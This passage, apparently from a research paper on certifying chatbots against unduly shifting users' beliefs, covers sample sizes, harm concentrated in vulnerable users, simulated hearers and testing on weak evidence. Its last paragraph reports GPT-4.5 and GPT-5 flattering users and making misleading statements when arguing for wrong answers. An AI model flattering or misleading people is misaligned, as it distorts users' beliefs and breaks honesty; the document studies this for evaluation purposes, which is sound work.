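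If reported probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.25, an experiment needs about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in one subject area or country didn't reliably carry over to another. Repeating the comparison for each of their three subject areas in each of their three countries would take about 7,000 people.

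A chatbot can also badly affect a few users without changing the average much. If it adds 0.5 to the excess shift of 2% of its users and nothing to anyone else's, the average rises by only 0.01. To detect this, evaluators would have to recruit people who are likely to be vulnerable, which is ethically awkward. Sabour and colleagues, for example, screened out people whose health might make them vulnerable to distress. Simulated hearers are most useful here, since an evaluator can give them extreme biases without hurting anyone.

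People tend to underreact to strong evidence, so a system tested only on strong evidence may show no excess shift even if it pushes people as hard as it can. A certificate should therefore cover weak evidence, where overreaction is more likely.

A certification should also name the model version tested. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 in their first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. On the questions that both models discussed, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. But when arguing for wrong answers, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. A developer that had certified GPT-4.5 would have had to repeat the process for GPT-5.
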